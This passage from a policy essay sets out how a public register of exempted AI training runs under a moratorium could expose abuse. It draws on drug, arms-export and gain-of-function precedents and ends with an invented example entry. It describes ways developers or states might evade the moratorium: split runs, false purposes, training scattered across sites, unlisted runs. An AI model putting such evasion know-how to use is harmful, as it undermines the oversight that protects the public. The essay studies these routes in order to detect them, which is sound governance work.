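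An AI developer could be just as selective in describing a refusal. It might tell its investors, or its own government, that the granting body had refused a run to favour a foreign competitor, when the real reason was poor security at its data centre. If the body had to keep all refusals secret, it could not correct the claim. The rules could require a developer that publicly describes a refusal to give up confidentiality on the points it raises, except where the details would spread a dangerous method.

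It would be risky for an AI register to copy in full the FDA's practice of publishing refusal letters. Rivals can learn from a letter about a weak drug trial or a badly run factory, but they seldom learn how to make something dangerous, as they might from the reasons for refusing to exempt a training run.

### Arms exports: private notices and public totals

European Union governments disclose refused arms exports mainly to one another. The Council of the European Union's *Tenth Annual Report according to Operative Provision 8* (2008) describes a procedure for consulting on "possible undercuts". An undercut happens when one government approves an arms sale that another has refused.

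The EU's 2008 export rules, in an annex to the UK government's *Annual Report on Strategic Export Controls 2008*, require each government to tell the other member governments which exports it refused and why. If another government receives a request for an essentially identical sale within three years, it must consult the first before approving it. It may still approve the sale but must explain its decision. Governments must keep the notices and consultations confidential.

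The EU's annual tables give the total refusals for each destination and type of equipment, but do not identify the companies. The EU also publishes a guide to how officials should apply the criteria. Readers can therefore compare the overall pattern of refusals with the general policy, but they can't check any single decision against it.

Private notices would matter most if several national bodies could exempt training runs, because a developer refused in one country could otherwise apply through a subsidiary in another. A single international agency like the one in the draft agreements would face a smaller problem, because a developer could resubmit the same run under a new name or purpose. The agency could catch this by searching its own records, without sending the file to every government.

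### Exceptions to the pause on pathogen research

The closest precedent for a moratorium with exemptions on dangerous research is the US government's pause on new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which began in October 2014. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced the pause to applicants in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

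ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, reported at the time that NIH had identified 18 projects that might be affected and expected the number to change. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said it had covered 21 proposed studies, 10 of which had eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions (Scientific American: *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Readers can't judge from these figures whether 10 exemptions were too many without knowing how those studies differed from the other 11.

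A review panel in the Department of Health and Human Services then took over the hardest cases. In 2018 it approved two bird flu projects, which the government did not announce. The journal *Science* first reported the approvals in February 2019, according to KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*. *Studies of Deadly Flu Virus, Once Banned, Are Set to Resume*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, reports that some scientists were outraged at how little they could learn about the decision.

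Two of the critics, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby, attacked the secrecy in the Washington Post. Inglesby later complained to NPR that the government had not named the reviewers. He wanted the review to include people from outside the funding agency and the field, and he wanted more public discussion before the work began. Without the names, nobody could tell whether the panel included outsiders or whether its members had an interest in the research.

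The scientists whose projects the panel had approved were open to some disclosure. Yoshihiro Kawaoka told NPR that NIH should disclose the review process as long as this did not endanger security or staff. Ron Fouchier would have accepted publication of a "coarse outline" of his plans. Secrecy also made the process harder for applicants. The virologist Angela Rasmussen called it "kind of a black box" for researchers (Zimmer and Mueller 2022).

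The panel reviewed only four projects before a new policy replaced it. ASPR's *Research Reviews* reports that the panel approved the two bird flu projects with changes and found the riskiest parts of two others, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. ASPR names the 2019 project and links to its public record because NIH funded the rest of it. NIH funded none of the 2024 project, so ASPR publishes no details of that proposal.

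Even with a count of four, the number of refusals depends on how they are defined. In its July 2025 description of the same website, GAO put the 2019 project among three that became acceptable after changes, which leaves one refusal. There were two refusals if the decisions are judged against what the applicants originally proposed. A register should therefore list partial refusals separately.

NIH staff made most of the decisions earlier, when they chose whether to send a project to the panel. A register of training runs could have the same gap if it left out rulings that a run needed no exemption. The Iran commission's ruling on waste uranium was a similar case, because it was not formally an exemption.

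### What the new American rules make public

In 2023 GAO urged the department to publish information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria, but the department had not done so by December 2025. GAO's 2026 report called for more openness about the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects supported. Officials at two agencies favoured publishing how many projects they had reviewed and how many they had not funded or approved because of risk. Another federal programme already publishes how many restricted experiments on dangerous agents it approves and denies each year.

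In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new policy on biological research. Section 6 of the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), calls for a public source of information about the research covered, including projects the government has stopped, where the law permits. This source must protect national security and intellectual property. The order also suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies had to tell the president's science office about any exceptions, but the order does not expressly require agencies to publish them.

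The resulting policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), guarantees the public less information. Under it, an independent body reviews research that might prove dangerous and publishes a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy does not specify whether the report must name projects, count refusals or give reasons. The body may leave out anything that could compromise national security, laboratory safety, business secrets, personal information or intellectual property.

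The body must also "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether the names will be public. The policy also does not set up the public list of stopped projects that the order described, although agencies could still create one. ASPR's website has a heading for 2026 reviews, with no cases under it yet.

The body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is not covered. A similar power would be useful for AI, because random audits of training runs that developers believed needed no exemption would check decisions that never reach the granting body.

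### When the method is the hazard

Suppose a developer wants to test whether someone could hide a large training run by spreading it across many sites. It asks to train a model with 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 chips, divided among 50 shipping containers in different cities. The question matters to inspectors, but the granting body refuses because a successful experiment would produce a working method for evading the moratorium.

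| What the body publishes | What outsiders could check | What a government planning a secret run could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly counts by category | Whether the body refuses safety research, and how often | Very little, if the categories are broad |
| Reasons without the applicant's name | Whether the refusal fits the published criteria | That experts expect scattered training to work |
| Full reasons after a delay | The whole decision, too late to help the applicant | The method, if it is still unknown |

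Counts are the safest option as long as they are grouped by the purpose of the run. If the table had a separate line for "dangerous method", intelligence services could learn from a single refusal there that somebody had found one. Small numbers are also a risk, because a reader who knew that one company had prepared a safety run that year could link a lone refusal to that company. The body could publish one table by purpose and another by the applicant's country, without combining them. Outsiders could then look for favouritism towards the great powers with less risk of identifying a particular request.

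Leaving out the applicant's name would work well for most refusals. Other applicants could learn from a reason such as "The applicant asked for three times the computation that similar scan-reading models need", and it would reveal little to rivals. For the scattered run, leaving out the name would protect the developer's reputation but still expose the method. The body would have to give a standard reason instead, such as "the expected benefit did not justify the risk", and use it for every refusal on safety grounds. If it used that sentence only for dangerous methods, readers would soon learn what it meant.

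Delaying publication would help if a refusal revealed a product plan, but not if it revealed a way to hide training. The body could publish the rest of the file on schedule and withhold the description of the method, but most of its reasoning would concern that method.

None of these options would let the public judge whether the refusal was right. The developer should still receive the full reasons in confidence and be able to appeal. A few reviewers from outside the granting body could also compare each refused file with the most similar approved one, then publish in how many pairs they could not explain the different outcomes. Naming these reviewers and the officials who made the decisions would reveal nothing about the method, though it might expose them to lobbying or espionage.

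Even with secrecy, the developer would still have the method in its files. Its engineers could test parts of it in runs too small to need an exemption, so inspectors would have to know about the refusal and what to look for.

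## The smallest public entry that would still expose abuse

Yearly totals can cover refused requests, but every exempted run needs its own public entry. The entry must contain enough for outsiders to notice misuse of the exemption without giving rivals a capability roadmap. A sensible way to choose its contents is to list the likely abuses and work out which facts an outsider would need to notice each one.

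### Six abuses and the facts that expose them

The granting body might favour certain countries or companies. An outsider could detect this by comparing requests for similar work, using only the applicant's country, a broad purpose, an approximate size, and the dates of the request and the decision. If American medical runs usually received permission in five weeks and Brazilian runs of the same size took nine months, Brazil would have good grounds to demand an explanation, even without knowing how any of the models worked.

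A developer might also give a false purpose. Outsiders can compare the stated purpose with what the company later sells, though they can't inspect the model. To do this, they need to know the developer's name, the purpose, and any limits on later use of the model. If the entry allows only hospital use and the company launches a chatbot four months later, a competitor has a reason to complain. A run falsely registered as a safety experiment is much harder to spot, because the developer may never release the model.

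A third abuse is splitting, in which a developer that expects to be refused one very large run requests several smaller ones and combines them. Readers could add up the entries only if each named the developer's ultimate owner, since subsidiaries often have different names. Each entry should also give the register number of any earlier run whose finished model the new run continues to train.

A reader needs both the permitted and the actual computation to see that a run exceeded its limit. Outsiders cannot measure the actual figure, so inspectors have to supply it. Publishing the two figures as ranges could hide a violation. If a run limited to 2×10^25 FLOP used 5×10^25, the entry would show 10^25 to 10^26 for both. A short finding from the inspectors, such as "within limit" or "limit exceeded", would expose the violation without revealing either number.

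Endless renewal is the easiest abuse to detect, because a reader only has to count the extensions. The register must therefore keep the original end date and the date of each extension when it adds new ones. A developer could also let an exemption lapse and request a new one for the same work, which is another reason to link related entries.

The hardest abuse to expose is a run left off the register, because there is no entry to read. Outsiders can draw a conclusion from a missing entry only if the register is complete. The agreement could make an exemption valid only once its public entry appears. A government that found an unlisted run above the limit would then know that the run was unauthorised.

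### What earlier proposals would publish

The closest existing proposals cover AI models or whole companies rather than exempted runs, and the earliest would publish almost nothing. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, tell their government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Officials would keep these details confidential. The paper contrasted this with the public database in a draft of the EU's AI Act, and argued that protecting some commercial details encourages innovation. To enforce registration, the proposal would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

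*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar scheme in much more detail. Developers would report information such as computation, data, hardware, security measures and test results, and review their entries twice a year. Almost everything would stay confidential, because publication could expose data centres to sabotage, show malicious users what a model can do, or encourage a race. The only public feature would be a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model.

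A search page would do little to expose abuse of exemptions, because readers would need to know about a run before searching for it and could never see how many exemptions one country held. It suits customers, who know which product they want to buy. McKernon and colleagues also require registration only before deployment, which is too late for a moratorium, since a moratorium has to stop an unauthorised run before it starts.

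Both proposals do contain a useful enforcement idea, which is to make third parties check. Some leading developers mainly rent their chips from other companies (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A moratorium could therefore forbid data centres from starting a run above the limit until the customer supplies a register number and the operator finds the matching public entry.

Later proposals deal with training itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would give only governments the details of current and planned runs, including the computation, data and training objectives. Information about risks would also go to other developers and independent experts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and may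 eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches. Exemptions would begin at the approval stage.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, asks more directly what the public should know before a run starts. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to its benefits. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that companies could share under this promise, including the planned dates and FLOP, the expected capabilities, the computing site, and who will test the model and for how long.

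For most items, Belfield gives the costs and benefits of publication without recommending for or against it. On security, Belfield recommends telling the public whether a company considers its protection sufficient and giving the details to the government. A register could treat the size of a run similarly, except that inspectors, not the company, would state whether the run had met the condition.

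Belfield also proposes comparing the dates, FLOP, amount of data and expected capabilities, which should be roughly in proportion. Including the number of chips would make the comparison more precise. A developer that declared 10^26 FLOP for 60 days on the 5,000 chips in the earlier example would be wrong by a factor of ten. These figures would also reveal the developer's efficiency, so inspectors should make this check from the confidential file.

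### Company-wide measures and their limits

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of its own work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's aim of minimising "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". The measures cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

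These figures describe a whole company, so they could all be accurate even if one of its training runs broke the terms of an exemption. A single week may also be unrepresentative, especially if the company chooses it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that some such measures may be too sensitive to share with anyone except governments or auditors.

Anthropic's counting rule is more useful for a register. Anthropic counted computation as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so ambiguous projects did not inflate the safety share. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They want definitions that still hold when companies reframe their projects. The simplest such definition would count everything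 an AI company does as capability work, but it would leave no separate allowance for safety.

A register that sorts runs by purpose could put any run that might produce a general-purpose model in the general-purpose class, even if the application called it medical research. The developer could use the medical class only if inspectors agreed that the model could do little else. Developers would then gain less from false labels, and readers could trust the listed class more.

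Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures of a company's computation, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would also include short descriptions of about 30 projects that the company had not counted as capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be selected. If 5% of the computation in that category had a false label, 30 independent draws would have a 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, chance of selecting at least one falsely labelled project, though someone would still have to recognise that its description was wrong.

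A register with 20 entries is too small for a sample of 30, but the granting body could pick a few closed runs at random each year and publish a fuller account of what they were for. A developer that had given a false purpose would not know whether its run would be picked. The granting body would still have to leave dangerous methods out of these accounts.

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. In the accompanying post, they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. An error of that size may be tolerable for a plan that caps capability research at 15% of a company's computation, but it is large compared with an exempted run. If the 6% refers to all of a company's computation, then for a company with a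 million chips like those in the earlier example, the error would equal the computation of 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

A company-wide audit cannot rule out an unlisted run, though it makes one harder to hide. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that such audits still matter because almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

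Audits of the leading developers would also leave many chips unexamined. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Outsiders could use Epoch AI's later estimates of how much computation five of these developers use to ask whether the exempted runs on the register were plausible for a company of that size. The estimates would not help with a run on a government's own chips.

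### Choosing the fields

None of these proposals would publish all the facts needed to expose the six abuses. The list in the table below combines the proposals with the precedents in earlier sections. No government or organisation has adopted or tested it.

| Field | Abuse it helps expose | Information it leaks | Safest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, with the number of any earlier run it continues | Unlisted runs, splitting, renewal | How many exemptions exist | Exact and consecutive, at once |
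| State | Favouritism | Which countries are training large models | Exact, at once |
| Developer and ultimate owner | Splitting, false purpose | Who can afford a large run | Exact, at once |
| Purpose class | False purpose, favouritism | A product area or a military aim | One of a short fixed list, at once |
| Permitted size band | Favouritism, splitting | The developer's budget and ambition | Threefold band for single-task models, tenfold for general-purpose ones |
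| Dates | Favouritism, renewal | When a new model may exist | Exact days for the request and decision, months for training; old dates stay visible |
| Conditions | False purpose | Plans for the finished model | Standard phrases, at once |
| Decision and vote | Favouritism | Governments' positions | Vote totals at once, each state's vote after a delay; refusals in yearly totals |
| Status and inspectors' finding | Excess size, false purpose | Roughly when a run ended | Quarterly for all entries; violations at once |
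| Size band actually used | Excess size, inflated requests | Efficiency, if rivals know the test scores | Banded, and delayed by a year for general-purpose models |
| Commitment code | Later changes to the file | Nothing useful | Exact, at once |
| Note of what is withheld | Secrecy that hides another abuse | That a secret exists | The same wording for every run in a class |

The width of the size bands greatly affects secrecy. With the tenfold band in the earlier example, a rival that knows a model's test score is left with about 15 months of uncertainty about the developer's lead. A threefold band would leave only about seven months, roughly Finke's estimate of the American lead over China, so general-purpose models need the wider band. For a model that only reads scans, a threefold band would reveal little to rivals and let readers compare applicants much more closely.

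How much a published vote would reveal depends on the agreement's voting rules. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, permission already implies that neither the United States nor China used its veto. The book's draft requires two-thirds of a fifteen-member council, so a vote of 10 to 5 would show that an exemption had barely passed. Publishing each state's vote immediately could invite retaliation, but publishing it after the run would still let outsiders look for governments that always support each other's requests.

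The granting body should update the status of every run on the same four days each year. If it changed an entry on the day training ended, a spy would know when to look for the finished weights. It should also mark every finished run "closed", whether the run succeeded, failed or stopped early, because rivals can learn from failures. Violations are the exception, because other governments need to hear of them at once.

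The note on what is withheld can be modeled on the arrangement between METR and Anthropic. METR states that its report describes, in a table or in the text, every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know about each important redaction, even if they can't see what was removed. A register could offer the same assurance with a standard note for each purpose class, so that unusual wording doesn't draw attention to one run.

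The entry leaves out the site, the chips, the exact FLOP, the test scores, the data and the method. Without the site, a government that finds an unfamiliar data centre cannot match it to an entry. A version of the search page that McKernon and colleagues proposed could let a government submit a location and learn only whether an exemption covers it. The granting body would need to limit and record these searches, or a government could find the exempted sites by submitting the location of every large data centre.

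### One invented entry

Suppose Larkfield, an invented Canadian company, receives an exemption to train a general-purpose model for a safety experiment. The confidential file sets a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP. By July 2030, the public entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2029-017; continues no earlier run |
| State | Canada |
| Developer | Larkfield Research, owned by Larkfield Group |
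| Purpose class | Safety research on a general-purpose model |
| Permitted size | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Dates | Requested 5 February 2029; granted 19 March 2029; training permitted April to June 2029; no extensions |
| Conditions | No release or commercial use; weights deleted under inspection by December 2029 |
| Decision and vote | Granted, 12 to 3 |
| Status | Closed; inspectors found no violation |
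| Size used | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP |
| Commitment code | 9e41…c07b (shortened here from 64 characters) |
| Withheld | Site, hardware, exact FLOP, data, method and test scores, as for every run in this class |

If Larkfield is honest, it might use 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips about 46 days. A reader of the entry can see that the company trained within the permitted months, never asked for more time and had to delete the model. If a newspaper reports an unexplained large run in Canada, Larkfield and its government can point to the entry. A rival learns that a Canadian company trained a large model in the spring of 2029, but not how efficiently it did so.

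A critic who thinks the experiment was dangerous or pointless couldn't tell from the entry what question Larkfield was trying to answer. Other governments could read the specific purpose in the summary for all parties, the middle layer of the design described earlier. Journalists would have to wait for the file, and even then the granting body might still be withholding the method.

Now suppose Larkfield wants a much larger model that needs 6×10^25 FLOP, but requests three exemptions of 2×10^25 FLOP each and describes them as separate experiments. Three entries with the same owner and purpose class in consecutive months would look suspicious. However, the size bands only place the total between 3×10^25 and 3×10^26 FLOP, and three genuinely separate experiments would produce identical entries. Inspectors could settle the matter by checking whether each later run started from the previous run's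 weights.

If Larkfield divided the work into runs too small to need an exemption, the register would have no entries to add up. With an exemption threshold of 10^24 FLOP, that would take more than 60 runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to report each run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, so the agency could add up each owner's runs and investigate. The agency could also publish each owner's yearly total as a range. Outsiders could then see that a company with no exemptions had used as much computation as one with several.

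A harder case is a defence ministry that secretly trains a model without requesting an exemption. If a foreign government has noticed the data centre, it can search the register for the location, find that no exemption covers it, and demand an inspection. The missing exemption does not prove a violation, because the chips might be running finished models rather than training a new one. Inspectors would have to examine the machines and their records.

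If nobody has noticed a site, outsiders can't discover it from the register. The best chance of discovery may then come from someone who works there. An engineer whose superiors claim to have permission for a run could check the register and find no matching entry. That would be useful only if the engineer had a safe way to tell the inspectors.

These cases suggest a fairly modest role for the public entry. Its dates alone could prove endless renewal. For favouritism and splitting, it would give outsiders a specific question that someone with access to the files would have to answer. For a false purpose or an excessive run, the public would mostly depend on the inspectors' finding, though a product launch could sometimes reveal a false purpose. Finding an unlisted run would take inspectors, intelligence or an informant.

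### Publishing nothing, or everything

The case against any public register is serious. Without one, the governments best able to enforce a moratorium could still read every file. Few companies can afford large runs, so even a short public entry reveals something about one of them. McKernon and colleagues point out that a confidential registry is also faster to create, because it raises fewer legal questions and meets less resistance from companies. If states were negotiating a moratorium in an emergency, saving a few months could matter more than the quality of public oversight.

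Supporters of secrecy can also argue that the granting body could privately notify every party to the agreement of each exemption, to reduce the risk that one state attacks another's authorised run. An independent reviewer could read the files and publish a yearly opinion on whether the body had followed its rules, much as METR published its conclusions about Anthropic without most of the evidence.

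The private notices are the weak point in this plan. Some will probably leak, and rival intelligence services will soon have the facts that a short public entry would contain. It would mainly be journalists, employees and smaller companies who still lacked those facts. As in the Iran case, officials would also be unable to quote the documents that supported their decisions.

At the other extreme, the granting body could publish each decision and its full file the same day. Training runs are short, so outsiders who object need the facts immediately. Full publication would give a small country the same documents as the United States or China, and no official could hide an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive. Belfield notes that earlier disclosure would also help schools, job centres and safety testers prepare for a new model.

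Ritchie (2026) makes a similar argument about today's companies in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for openness, and their companies already know how much computation they used to train each model, so they could publish the figures almost at once. Ritchie presents this as a simple first step rather than full disclosure. Publishing them would give the public a much better basis for judging how quickly training is growing.

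Under a moratorium, publishing the full file on a general-purpose model at once would help spread the capabilities that the agreement was meant to restrict. The file would contain the method as well as the exact FLOP, and nobody can withdraw a method once rivals have copied it.

This danger is much smaller for single-task models. On the day of the decision, the granting body could publish the exact FLOP, the specific purpose and its reasons for granting the exemption, after removing trade secrets and any method that would also work for general-purpose models. It could start with full entries for these runs and short ones for safety experiments. After a year or two, it could compare how many real problems outsiders had found in each group and decide whether the short entries needed more detail.
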